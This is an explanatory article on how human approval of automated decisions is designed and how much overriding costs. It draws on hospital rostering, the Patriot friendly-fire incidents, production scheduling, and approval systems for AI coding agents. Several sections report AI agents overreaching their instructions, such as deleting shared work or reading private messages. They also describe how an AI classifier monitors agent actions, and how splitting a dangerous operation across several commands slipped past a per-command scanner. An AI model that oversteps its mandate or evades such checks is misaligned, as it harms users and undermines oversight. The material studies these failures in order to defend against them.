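# Human sign-off on automated decisions and the cost of overriding them

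## What is a sign-off, and what does an override cost?

A sign-off is a person's approval of an automated proposal before it takes effect. For example, hospital software drafts a staff roster and a ward manager approves it. A risk-assessment program recommends that a court release a defendant on bail, and a judge decides. An AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools) may have to ask its user before it runs a command on the user's computer.

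The *reviewer* is the person who can approve, change or stop the proposal, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision to change or stop it. Reviewers are meant to catch errors before they do harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on this kind of oversight because a person can still step in before the system's output has any effect. The EDPS also warns that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve decisions. One reason is that overriding has a cost, and if that cost is high enough, a reviewer will let through a proposal she would otherwise have rejected.

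### One shift, from proposal to execution

Hospital rostering in England shows the whole sequence, and most of its steps leave a record. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2020), national guidance for health service employers, says rostering software should be able to generate rosters automatically. Suppose such a program assigns a nurse to a Saturday night shift ten weeks ahead. At this stage the assignment is only a *proposal*, a database entry that nobody has to act on.

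*Roster Analyser SOP* (Miah, 2026), a procedure for managers at East London NHS Foundation Trust, describes how the rostering system then notifies two levels of approvers and displays their deadlines. During the review period, the manager opens an analysis page that compares the roster's cost with the ward's budget and flags unfilled shifts, missing skills and shifts without a nurse in charge. The picture behind the figures ranges from blue sky for a good roster to a thunderstorm for a very bad one. The system blocks approval with an error message while any absence request is awaiting a decision. When everything is in order, the person who created the roster approves it. Under the national guidance, a senior member of the clinical staff then gives final approval.

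The ward then publishes the roster at least six weeks before it starts, and ideally twelve. Leeds Community Healthcare's *E Rostering Procedure* (2026) has the same six-week minimum and a similar order of work, in which managers produce, approve, maintain and finalise each roster. Rosters need maintaining after publication because people fall ill and swap shifts. Under the national guidance, wards should record such changes as they happen, keep them to a minimum, and review them and the reasons for them in monthly staffing meetings.

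*Execution* is the moment when the decision takes effect, in this case when the nurse works the Saturday night. *Lead time* is the time left between a decision and its execution. A manager might take the nurse off the shift nine weeks ahead, or on Friday evening with a lead time of about a day. Hospitals already measure something similar. NHS England and NHS Improvement's earlier guide, *Nursing and midwifery e-rostering* (2019), told hospital trusts to monitor how far ahead managers approve rosters and to report the figure to their boards. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust, one of the cases in the 2020 guidance, raised its average from 3.4 weeks to 5.37, still short of six weeks.

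The *commit point* is the point between proposal and execution after which nobody can change the decision at an acceptable cost. It depends on what a change would cost and how much is at stake, so it differs from publication, which is a formal step with a set date. Two weeks before a shift, a hospital ward may still find cover from its bank, the hospital's own pool of temporary staff. With less notice, it may need a more expensive agency nurse or find nobody at all. By then, a manager who merely prefers a different mix of staff has probably passed her commit point, but one who discovers that nobody on the shift can handle the ward's equipment has not, and will make the change an hour beforehand if she must.

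*Undoing* means reversing a decision, or what people have already done because of it. Before publication, the manager undoes an assignment by editing a field. After publication, she also has to reach the nurse, who may have arranged her weekend around the shift. Once the nurse has worked the night, the assignment cannot strictly be undone, and the hospital can only make amends, for instance with time off later.

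### Effort cost, disruption cost and personal cost

The *override cost* is everything that changing or stopping the proposal costs, to whoever has to bear it. It has three parts.

*Effort cost* is the time and attention needed to examine a proposal, change it and give reasons. Under the pre-approval checklist in the 2020 guidance, the manager has to confirm, among other things, that every shift has someone on it, that the software has used up everyone's contracted hours, that leave and sickness records are right, and that people who have left the ward are off the roster. Changing the proposal often takes more effort than examining it. If the manager removes the nurse from Saturday night, that leaves an empty shift and a nurse with unused hours. Both are faults on the same checklist, and repairing them may mean moving other people. Approving the proposal unread takes a few seconds. A conscientious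 manager examines the proposal either way, so an override adds only the repair and the explanation. For a manager inclined to approve on sight, it adds the examining too.

*Disruption cost* is the cost of undoing preparations and commitments that already rest on the proposal. The nurse has found someone to look after her children on Saturday night, and must now cancel and find someone for Tuesday. Such costs usually do not appear in the accounts, but New York City law puts a price on them for one industry. An employer who cuts a fast-food worker's hours owes the worker $20 per change with less than 14 days' notice and $75 with less than 24 hours' notice, according to *NYC Fast Food Workers' Rights*, a workplace notice of June 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces these premiums. The employer owes no premium if the worker asked for the change in writing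 or traded shifts with a colleague, so the charge is for disrupting the worker's plans rather than for changing the schedule.

*Personal cost* is what the reviewer risks by overriding, such as blame, a missed target or a quarrel. Under the 2020 guidance, hospitals should report to their boards, at least monthly and by team, the share of shifts that the software filled. Each time a manager replaces the software's choice with her own, she risks lowering her team's figure. The statistics report that Miah describes lists who approved each roster, the share of it they filled by hand and the share that changed after approval. The same East London trust's rostering policy (ELFT, 2025) makes senior managers responsible for ensuring that all rosters comply with the performance indicators and that approvals keep to the agreed timetable. None of this amounts to a penalty for overriding, and a manager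 with good reasons may have nothing to fear. Whether having her name and numbers on view together deters her depends on what her superiors do with the report.

Of the three, only disruption cost has to depend on lead time. If *t* is the lead time, the total can be written as

C(*t*) = E + D(*t*) + P

with E for effort, D for disruption and P for personal cost. D varies with *t* because of what it consists of. When the software has only just produced the roster, nobody has prepared anything and D is close to zero; as the shift approaches, more people rely on the assignment and D tends to rise. Nothing comparable follows from the definitions of E and P. The checklist is as long at nine weeks as at two. A better screen shortens the work at any lead time, and a rule that every change needs a written reason lengthens it.

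E and P can also change with the date. The same checklist is harder for a manager in a hurry, and a manager who reopens a roster just before the approval deadline may miss the six-week target, so her personal cost jumps on that date. The hospital could move that jump by changing the deadline, or remove it by not counting rosters that a manager delayed for good reason. Neither decision would change the lead time of the shift or give the nurse back her cancelled childcare. So if reviewers override less as execution approaches, disruption isn't necessarily the reason.

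The manager bears the effort and personal consequences of an override, while much of the disruption falls on the nurse and the colleagues who cover for her. A manager who follows her own interests may therefore override too freely at short notice, when others bear the harm, and too rarely at long notice, when a change would harm nobody but would worsen her figures. The New York premium partly corrects the first error by shifting some of the burden of disruption from the worker to the employer, but it doesn't address the second.

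### Consent and veto on the Sheridan and Verplank scale

Engineers have a standard ten-level scale for describing how much of a decision a machine takes over. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators on the surface control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The paraphrase below follows the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

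| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
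| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts on its own |

Sign-off in the full sense is level 5, which uses a *consent rule* under which nothing happens unless the reviewer approves. Level 6 uses a *veto rule*, so the action goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it in time. The hospital roster is at level 5. It would move to level 6 if the software published it automatically at the six-week mark unless the manager had objected. She would see the same screen and have the same powers, but if she were too busy to look that week, the roster would be published unchecked rather than delayed until she approved it.

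A consent rule can include a time limit without becoming a veto rule. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software in which people and programs analyse data together, includes a system that proposes to merge or split groups of documents and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The system performs the merge when the user clicks "accept". It would be following a veto rule only if it also went ahead when the user did nothing.

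The survey still sorts its systems by the ten levels and found five of them in use, but the scale has long had critics. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves divided automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further, replacing the single line from human control to computer control with separate axes for automation and human control, so a design can score high on both.

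The scale also leaves out override cost. Its levels specify who has the final say, but not how hard it is for a reviewer to reject a proposal. A reviewer who can reject one with a click works at level 5, and so does one who must fill in a form, telephone a superior and explain herself at the monthly meeting.

### Reading an override rate

The *override rate* is the share of proposals that reviewers change or stop. Existing records do not always contain it. In the East London statistics report, the column whose name comes closest is the share changed since approval, but it leaves out every correction the manager made before approving, and it presumably includes swaps and sick leave, which are unrelated to the quality of the software's proposals. Another column, the share rostered by hand, may include shifts that the software never tried to fill. To compute an override rate properly, a hospital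 must keep the original proposal and compare it with what the manager approved.

Even a correctly calculated override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were good. If software fills a roster of 200 shifts and makes 10 bad assignments, a manager who changes exactly those 10 has an override rate of 5%. So does a manager who changes 10 good assignments and misses all the bad ones. A third manager who changes only 2 of the bad assignments has a rate of 1%, and all her overrides are right, but she lets 8 bad assignments through. Judging a reviewer also requires knowing how many of her overrides were improvements and how many of the bad proposals she caught. Both require an independent way to tell bad proposals from good ones, which is usually the hard part.

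An automated system may have a low override rate because its proposals are good and reviewers have little to correct. The rate will also be low if reviewers are inattentive, whether through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking, or through *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. And it will be low if overriding is so burdensome that reviewers leave alone the faults they notice. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that the system works, although people who run automated systems like to cite it as proof.

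Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgement. Officers could also follow the tool this often because overriding it was difficult or risky for them. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to know how many of the accepted assessments were wrong and what happened to officers who departed from an assessment.

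There is better evidence about cost from Poland. From 2014 to 2019, its public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support, and advisors had formal authority to override the result. According to the EDPS, the advisors had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Heavy workloads raise effort cost and a superior's disapproval is a personal cost, both unrelated to lead time.

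The three explanations can also be true together, and one can cause another. The EDPS points out that reviewers grow less vigilant when errors are rare, so a good system may eventually make its reviewers inattentive. A reviewer who knows she will never be allowed to change a proposal also has little reason to read it closely. The following sections still treat system quality, attention and cost separately because they call for different tests and remedies. Checking accepted proposals against later outcomes measures the quality of the system, while planting known errors among the proposals measures the reviewer's attention. Testing whether cost holds reviewers back requires raising or lowering the cost of an override while the proposals stay the same, then seeing whether the override rate changes. As for remedies, more training for the Polish advisors would have achieved little in the offices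 where managers had forbidden overrides.

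## How is an approval step designed?

The designer of an approval step must decide what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer, how much a single approval covers, who gives it, and which actions don't need one. These choices affect how closely reviewers examine proposals and how hard it is to reject them.

### When the reviewer does not answer

The choice between a consent rule and a veto rule matters only for proposals that the reviewer doesn't get to in time. Suppose that a share *q* of these are bad, that a good one brings a benefit *B* if it goes ahead on time, and that a bad one does harm *H*. Letting them all go ahead, as a veto rule does, is worthwhile on average if

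(1 − *q*)*B* > *qH*

If 5% of actions are bad, a veto rule is the better default as long as a bad action does less than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. Tidying a calendar easily meets this condition, but wiring money to a stranger does not.

A veto rule also needs a set period for objections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that, for medium-risk actions, the software show a notification and give the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. A user watching the screen can object in that time, but if the user is away, the action goes ahead without anyone having reviewed it.

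Requiring consent gives little protection when the reviewer has misunderstood the proposal, even though nothing happens without a yes. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automated systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so did not stop the automation, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on conflicts in how the automation carried out an instruction, above all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the systems and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next. All the pilots worked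 under consent, so the study can't show whether a veto rule would have worked better. The results do suggest that an approval screen should show what the system will do beyond what the reviewer asked for.

Time pressure is the usual argument for a veto rule, since a missile can hit before anyone approves a response. The best-known case is the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, hitting eight and probably the ninth, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. They also fired on two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), the Patriot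 unit had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Software that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

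The veto rule itself may not have been at fault. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded US Central Command's finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado had "fired in perceived self-defense" under existing procedures, which sounds more like a human decision than a failure to object. The public version of the Board's report doesn't make clear who or what started each launch. A crew would have struggled under either rule, because the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly and a battery often had little information from other units. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' skill at following other air traffic, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Board called for more operator control, and for the changes to software,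 displays and training that would make that control useful.

### One action, a batch or a whole plan

A reviewer who approves each action separately sees exactly what is about to happen, but she may have to approve actions all day. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian give the example of a programmer who asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reorganise a program's login code. That one request can bring up dozens of approval prompts.

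Batching decisions reduces the number of approval prompts. One signature on a ward roster, for example, covers hundreds of shifts, and the manager can still change any of them individually. A batch that reviewers could only accept or refuse whole would be much worse. To stop one bad deletion among twenty, they would have to reject nineteen good ones, so many would let the bad one through.

Users who approve a plan are approving work before most of it is done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the two rates measure different things. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and little work is lost at that stage, whereas a request to run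 a routine command rarely deserves a refusal. Showing that reviewers catch more errors in plans would require planting the same errors in plans and permission requests.

Plans do have one clear advantage, because some harms are invisible in any single step. For example, an agent might download a file, mark it as a program and then run it. Each command is ordinary, but together they run unknown code from the internet. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested software from their own company, Pheo, that checks an agent's commands one at a time. The software detected the danger when one command did everything, but missed all three test cases that spread the same operation over several commands.

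*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on ways to show reviewers this kind of accumulation. The researchers gave 80 volunteers twelve approval decisions each, on one of four screens. The first screen showed only a conventional request. The second added the details of the action. The third also listed the relevant policy and the agent's earlier actions in chronological order. The fourth linked those earlier actions to the request and displayed their combined consequence. The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether the arrangement alone changes what people approve.

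The weakness of plan approval is that the agent may not follow the plan. Taneja and Weber had an AI agent follow the installation instructions for 39 add-ons and compared the 144 commands it ran with those instructions. Only two matched word for word, and 50 were of a type that appeared nowhere in the documented code. All 50 were general commands, and none was of a more dangerous type than those in the documents. Someone who approved the instructions would have approved little of what ran, though the departures in this sample were mild.

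Designers can also use different units of approval for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run large computations. By default, an agent can edit files freely within the user's own project but needs confirmation each time it submits a computation, so the user is asked before a set of small edits leads to a large computation.

### Who signs

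The approver may be the person who requested the work, a colleague, or an outside body. Software companies have tried all three, and many once required a committee, called a change advisory board, to approve changes before they reached customers. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme on software delivery, reports in *Streamlining change approval* that approval by such a board or by a senior manager harms delivery performance.

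The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, gives the finding in more detail (quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*). Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deploy changes, deployed less often, and were slower to restore service after a failure. Outside approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed, even though its purpose is to prevent failures.

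These are correlations, however. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. If so, a board that brought a high failure rate down to the average would appear to have no effect. The evidence on delay is stronger because the mechanism is clear. A change has to wait while someone outside the team learns what the team already knows.

DORA (2019) recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development instead. This still separates author from approver, as some regulations require. The two roles also seem separate when a user approves a command written by an AI agent, but the user often knows only what the agent has told her about it.

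Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for what is lost when author and reviewer share blind spots. For a task *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the author makes an error and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of tasks on which an error gets past both of them is

P(escape) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over tasks and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the tasks on which the author errs are also those on which the reviewer misses errors. Suppose the author errs on 10% of tasks and the reviewer misses 20% of errors. If these chances are the same for every task, 2% of tasks end in an uncaught error. Now suppose half the tasks are easy and never go wrong, while on the hard half the author errs 20% of the time and the reviewer misses 40% of errors. The averages are unchanged, but uncaught errors double to 4%. Ghanem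 points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view loses some of her independence too. A second signature therefore adds most when the second person works from different information.

### Which actions need no approval

Nobody can usefully approve every action, so designers sort them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software first applies rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow harmless ones, and a person decides the rest. Ghanem also considers how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed it is to attackers.

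Reversibility is a good criterion because a mistake that can be undone can also be reviewed afterwards, but it needs care when an action involves access to information. *PegasusAI Studio* exempts read-only actions, such as opening logs, from approval, which is sensible on a scientific platform. If an assistant has access to someone's private messages, reading them may itself be the harm, and it can't be undone.

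Products combine several such methods. Wang and colleagues examined 21 commercial and open-source agents as of April 2026, along with 59 papers and 26 security add-ons. Sixteen of the 21 products let users limit what the agent can reach, such as particular folders. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and fourteen accepted written policies. None used the two approaches that the academic papers favoured, which were checking each action against the user's original intention and labelling data by how far the agent should trust it. Wang and colleagues conclude that human participation is indispensable but that every current form of it is inadequate. Approval prompts tire people. Limits tend to widen as users click "always allow", and nothing narrows them again. A policy written as an ordinary text file relies on the agent itself to interpret and obey it.

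A *standing rule* is a decision a user makes once for a whole class of actions, typically "allow", "ask" or "never". In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) argue that rules should differ between users because users have different needs. They surveyed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Rules that let users skip approval prompts are often too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Of the users it counted, 5% had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed programs such as Python that can run any code they receive, which is nearly the same in practice. A user who writes such a rule to avoid approving a harmless test script has also approved anything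 else the agent later does with Python.

### Automated review in Claude Code

In automated review, a second program replaces the human reviewer. Claude Code's *auto mode*, which uses an AI model to judge proposed actions, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, and that it would notify administrators of large organisations before any change to their default.

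Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that some actions skip. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, go ahead at once, as do those that the user's narrower standing rules allow. Auto mode suspends very broad rules because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check. The agent may also edit files within the project, where version control keeps the earlier versions. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks each action.

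The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no judgement, deliberately biased toward blocking, that clears most actions. If it flags an action, the model evaluates that action again with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see web pages or files the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions in them. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including mass deletion, disabling security logs and sending internal data outside.

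According to the August announcement, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even at the user's request. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add further prohibitions. When the classifier blocks any other action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without anyone to ask.

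The user isn't asked to approve actions that the classifier allows, and she has no set period in which to veto them. She can watch and interrupt, but otherwise she learns afterwards what happened, which is roughly level 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. How acceptable this is depends on the classifier's errors. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

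The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. It may also be too low, since Anthropic found the cases through employees' refusals and later checks, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to deleting shared work.

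After these measurements, Anthropic strengthened the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In Anthropic's own test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did. All these figures come from Anthropic, the vendor. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who already reads every prompt carefully.

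### An experiment with rules that users write

People who overlook problems when an agent interrupts them might decide better beforehand, when they have time to think. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, 11 that were necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond the request. Yan calls these seven *overreach*. They included buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip and reading private messages.

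One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and cleared eight, leaving each participant to decide the other ten, which included every action that overreached. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

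| | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between user-written rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce total time, although over a longer period the time taken to write them would be spread over more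 actions.

The rules failed mainly because most of them sent the decision back to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules returned 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically. Broad categories might explain some of the "ask" choices, since "never spend money" would also have blocked the ride to the airport. They can't explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, because every such action that day was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing else.

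It is less clear why they then approved so much. The 66.8% is inflated because people who wrote "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to more permissive participants. That explains only part of the difference, because even when every action the rules blocked is counted as a refusal, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. People may have trusted a prompt more because it followed from their own rule, but the experiment did not test that.

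The sample also has a weakness. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was small. The gap was larger in the original sample, at 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it. But only 16 of the 94 people in that sample were in the rules group, when equal chances would give about 31. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to write rules, and those who stayed may have been unusually compliant. The stakes were also imaginary, and some overreach was hardly objectionable. For example, 88% of the group that was asked to approve every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Still, even with "ask" as a cautious middle option, the participants who wrote rules approved each of the seven actions more often than either other group when prompted.

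### Ending approval after a clean run

Another proposal is to stop requiring approval for a type of agent action once the reviewer has approved *N* actions of that type in a row. A rejection resets the count to zero. Taneja and Weber ship such a rule in their company's product, with a default of ten approvals and a separate count for each type of action on each resource, such as a code repository.

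They argue that ten clean actions are too few to establish that an agent's error rate is low. If the agent's true error rate is *e*, the chance of *N* actions without an error is (1 − *e*)^*N*. An agent that erred on 25.9% of actions would complete ten without an error 5% of the time, so ten clean actions cannot exclude an error rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Excluding an error rate of 5% or more takes 59 clean actions, and excluding 2% or more takes 149.

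Since each rejection restarts the count, the reviewer has to decide many more requests than *N*. If *p* is the chance that one approval is clean, the expected number is

(1 − *p*^*N*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*N*)

Suppose *p* = 0.9 and *N* = 3. The first clean approval takes an average of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 requests. The reviewer then needs a second in a row, but there is a 0.1 chance that the next request fails and she has to start again. A run of two therefore takes an average of (1.11 + 1)/0.9 ≈ 2.35 requests, and a run of three takes (2.35 + 1)/0.9 ≈ 3.72. The formula gives the same answer, (1 − 0.729)/(0.1 × 0.729) ≈ 3.72. The average rises steeply for longer runs. With *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 59, it is about 392 requests.

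The rule's confidence level holds only for a single run of fixed length, so restarting the count after each rejection removes the guarantee. The threshold of 59 was supposed to exclude an agent that errs 5% of the time, and such an agent has only a 5% chance of passing on its first attempt. But because it can try again after every rejection, it passes after 392 requests on average. Any agent that is sometimes right will also pass eventually if the reviewer keeps restarting the count.

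The count also measures approvals rather than correct actions. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests, as Claude Code's users do on average, will give ten approvals in a row within about twelve requests, whether or not she reads them. Taneja and Weber acknowledge a related problem with careful reviewers, which is that every action counted towards the run has passed a human check that the rule then removes. The record therefore shows how the agent and reviewer perform together, not how the agent will perform alone. Even an error rate of 0.5% per action gives a 99.3% chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions.

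For these reasons, the product never waives approval for 13 of its 33 types of action, including destructively deleting data and using passwords, no matter how long the clean record is. Yan suggests a more modest use of past approvals. If a user repeatedly lets an assistant write to the same person, the software could propose a standing rule for that recipient alone, which the user could accept or reject.

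## Why does changing a decision cost more as execution approaches?

Late changes usually cost more because people start acting on a decision before it takes effect. Suppose a factory plans in March to build 100 bicycles in the last week of June. By mid-June, the factory has bought frames, a supplier has made wheels, and a haulier has reserved a lorry. Cutting the batch to 60 would have cost nothing in March, when nobody had acted on the plan, but in mid-June it leaves the factory with 40 unused sets of parts and a partly empty lorry.

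### How the cost builds up

Part of the cost comes from resources already committed. Money that the factory has spent on frames can't buy anything else, and cancelling a booked machine or lorry may incur a fee. Other people also plan around the decision. The haulier, for example, turns down another customer. The factory may never hear about such plans, so it will probably underestimate the disruption.

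Later decisions build on earlier ones. Once a factory decides to build 100 bicycles, it orders boxes, schedules the paint shop and promises delivery dates to shops. If the number changes, it has to revisit all of this. Alternatives also expire, which makes a late change expensive even if nobody has prepared anything. In March the factory could have bought extra frames from several suppliers, but in June it needs one with frames in stock and must pay what that supplier asks.

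These mechanisms can be written as a sum. If commitment *i* begins at lead time *t*ᵢ and costs *c*ᵢ to undo, the disruption cost at lead time *t* is

D(*t*) = Σ *c*ᵢ + A(*t*)

where the sum covers every commitment already in place (*t*ᵢ ≥ *t*) and A(*t*) is the extra price of the best alternative still available. The shape of D depends on how the commitments are spread. Forty commitments of $50 each, made at regular intervals, produce a nearly smooth rise to $2,000. Two commitments of $1,000 reach the same total in two steps. A cliff appears when one commitment dwarfs the others or the last alternative disappears, as when a ship leaves port with the bicycles on board.

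Steps and cliffs give a reviewer natural deadlines, since she can wait until just before the next one without raising the disruption cost, whereas on a smooth slope every day of waiting raises it a little. The formula doesn't guarantee a rise, however, because D falls whenever a commitment lapses, for instance when another manufacturer agrees to take the spare frames.

### Nervousness in factory schedules

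Production planners have worried about late changes since at least the 1970s, because their software kept generating them. A *master production schedule* states how many units of each finished product a factory will make each week. *Material requirements planning* (MRP) software works backwards from this schedule, using each product's list of parts, to calculate how many of each part the factory needs and when to order them. Because setting up a machine is expensive, the software often combines several weeks' demand into one batch. Planners use the term *nervousness* for what can happen next, when a slight change in a forecast moves whole batches and the changes spread to parts and suppliers.

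A small change in forecast demand can greatly change the cheapest production plan. Suppose each setup costs $80, storing a bicycle costs $1 a week, and customers want 50 bicycles in week 1, 44 in week 2 and 45 in week 3. The cheapest plan is to make 94 in week 1 and 45 in week 3, which costs $204 for two setups and a week's storage of 44 bicycles. If the forecast for week 2 rises to 46, the same pattern costs $206, and it becomes $1 cheaper to make 50 bicycles in week 1 and 91 in week 2. Two extra bicycles have cut the first batch by 44, moved the second forward by a week and roughly doubled its size. The wheel supplier, who was expecting weekly orders of 188, 0 and 90, must now deliver 100, 182 and 0.

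*Revisiting Rescheduling* (Li and Disney, 2017) reproduces one company's orders to a supplier. For delivery in week 3, the company forecast 2,160 units in week 1 and 5,940 in week 2, then ordered 5,400. A supplier can meet a late increase only by speeding up production or delivery, while a late cut leaves it with unwanted stock. Li and Disney add that suppliers may be unable to measure these costs or charge them directly to the customer who caused them. They also found no established formula for the cost of such changes, known as nervousness, so the cost curves in the planning literature are largely assumptions.

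Carlson, Jucker and Kropp (1979), in *Less Nervous MRP Systems*, proposed that the software should include the cost of changing the existing schedule alongside setup and storage costs. A setup then carries a higher charge if it wasn't in the previous schedule. In the bicycle example, any extra charge above $1 for a new setup in week 2 keeps the old pattern, and the factory makes 96 bicycles in week 1 instead of 94. The software can still use new forecasts, but it changes the schedule only when the saving exceeds the cost of the disruption. The difficulty is that someone has to estimate that cost.

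Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986), in *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, simulated this remedy against four others:

- freezing the schedule within the planning horizon, the stretch of future weeks that the schedule covers
- ordering parts in exactly the quantities needed instead of in batches, at every stage after the first
- holding safety stock, a reserve of finished goods or parts
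- forecasting demand beyond the end of the planning horizon

Charging for changes and freezing the schedule worked best under most conditions. Safety stock and exact ordering were not worth their cost. The simulations covered only the nervousness caused by adding new weeks to the end of the plan, which can change the best batches even if every forecast is right. They did not test uncertain demand, which is the main reason to hold safety stock.

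### How much of a schedule to freeze

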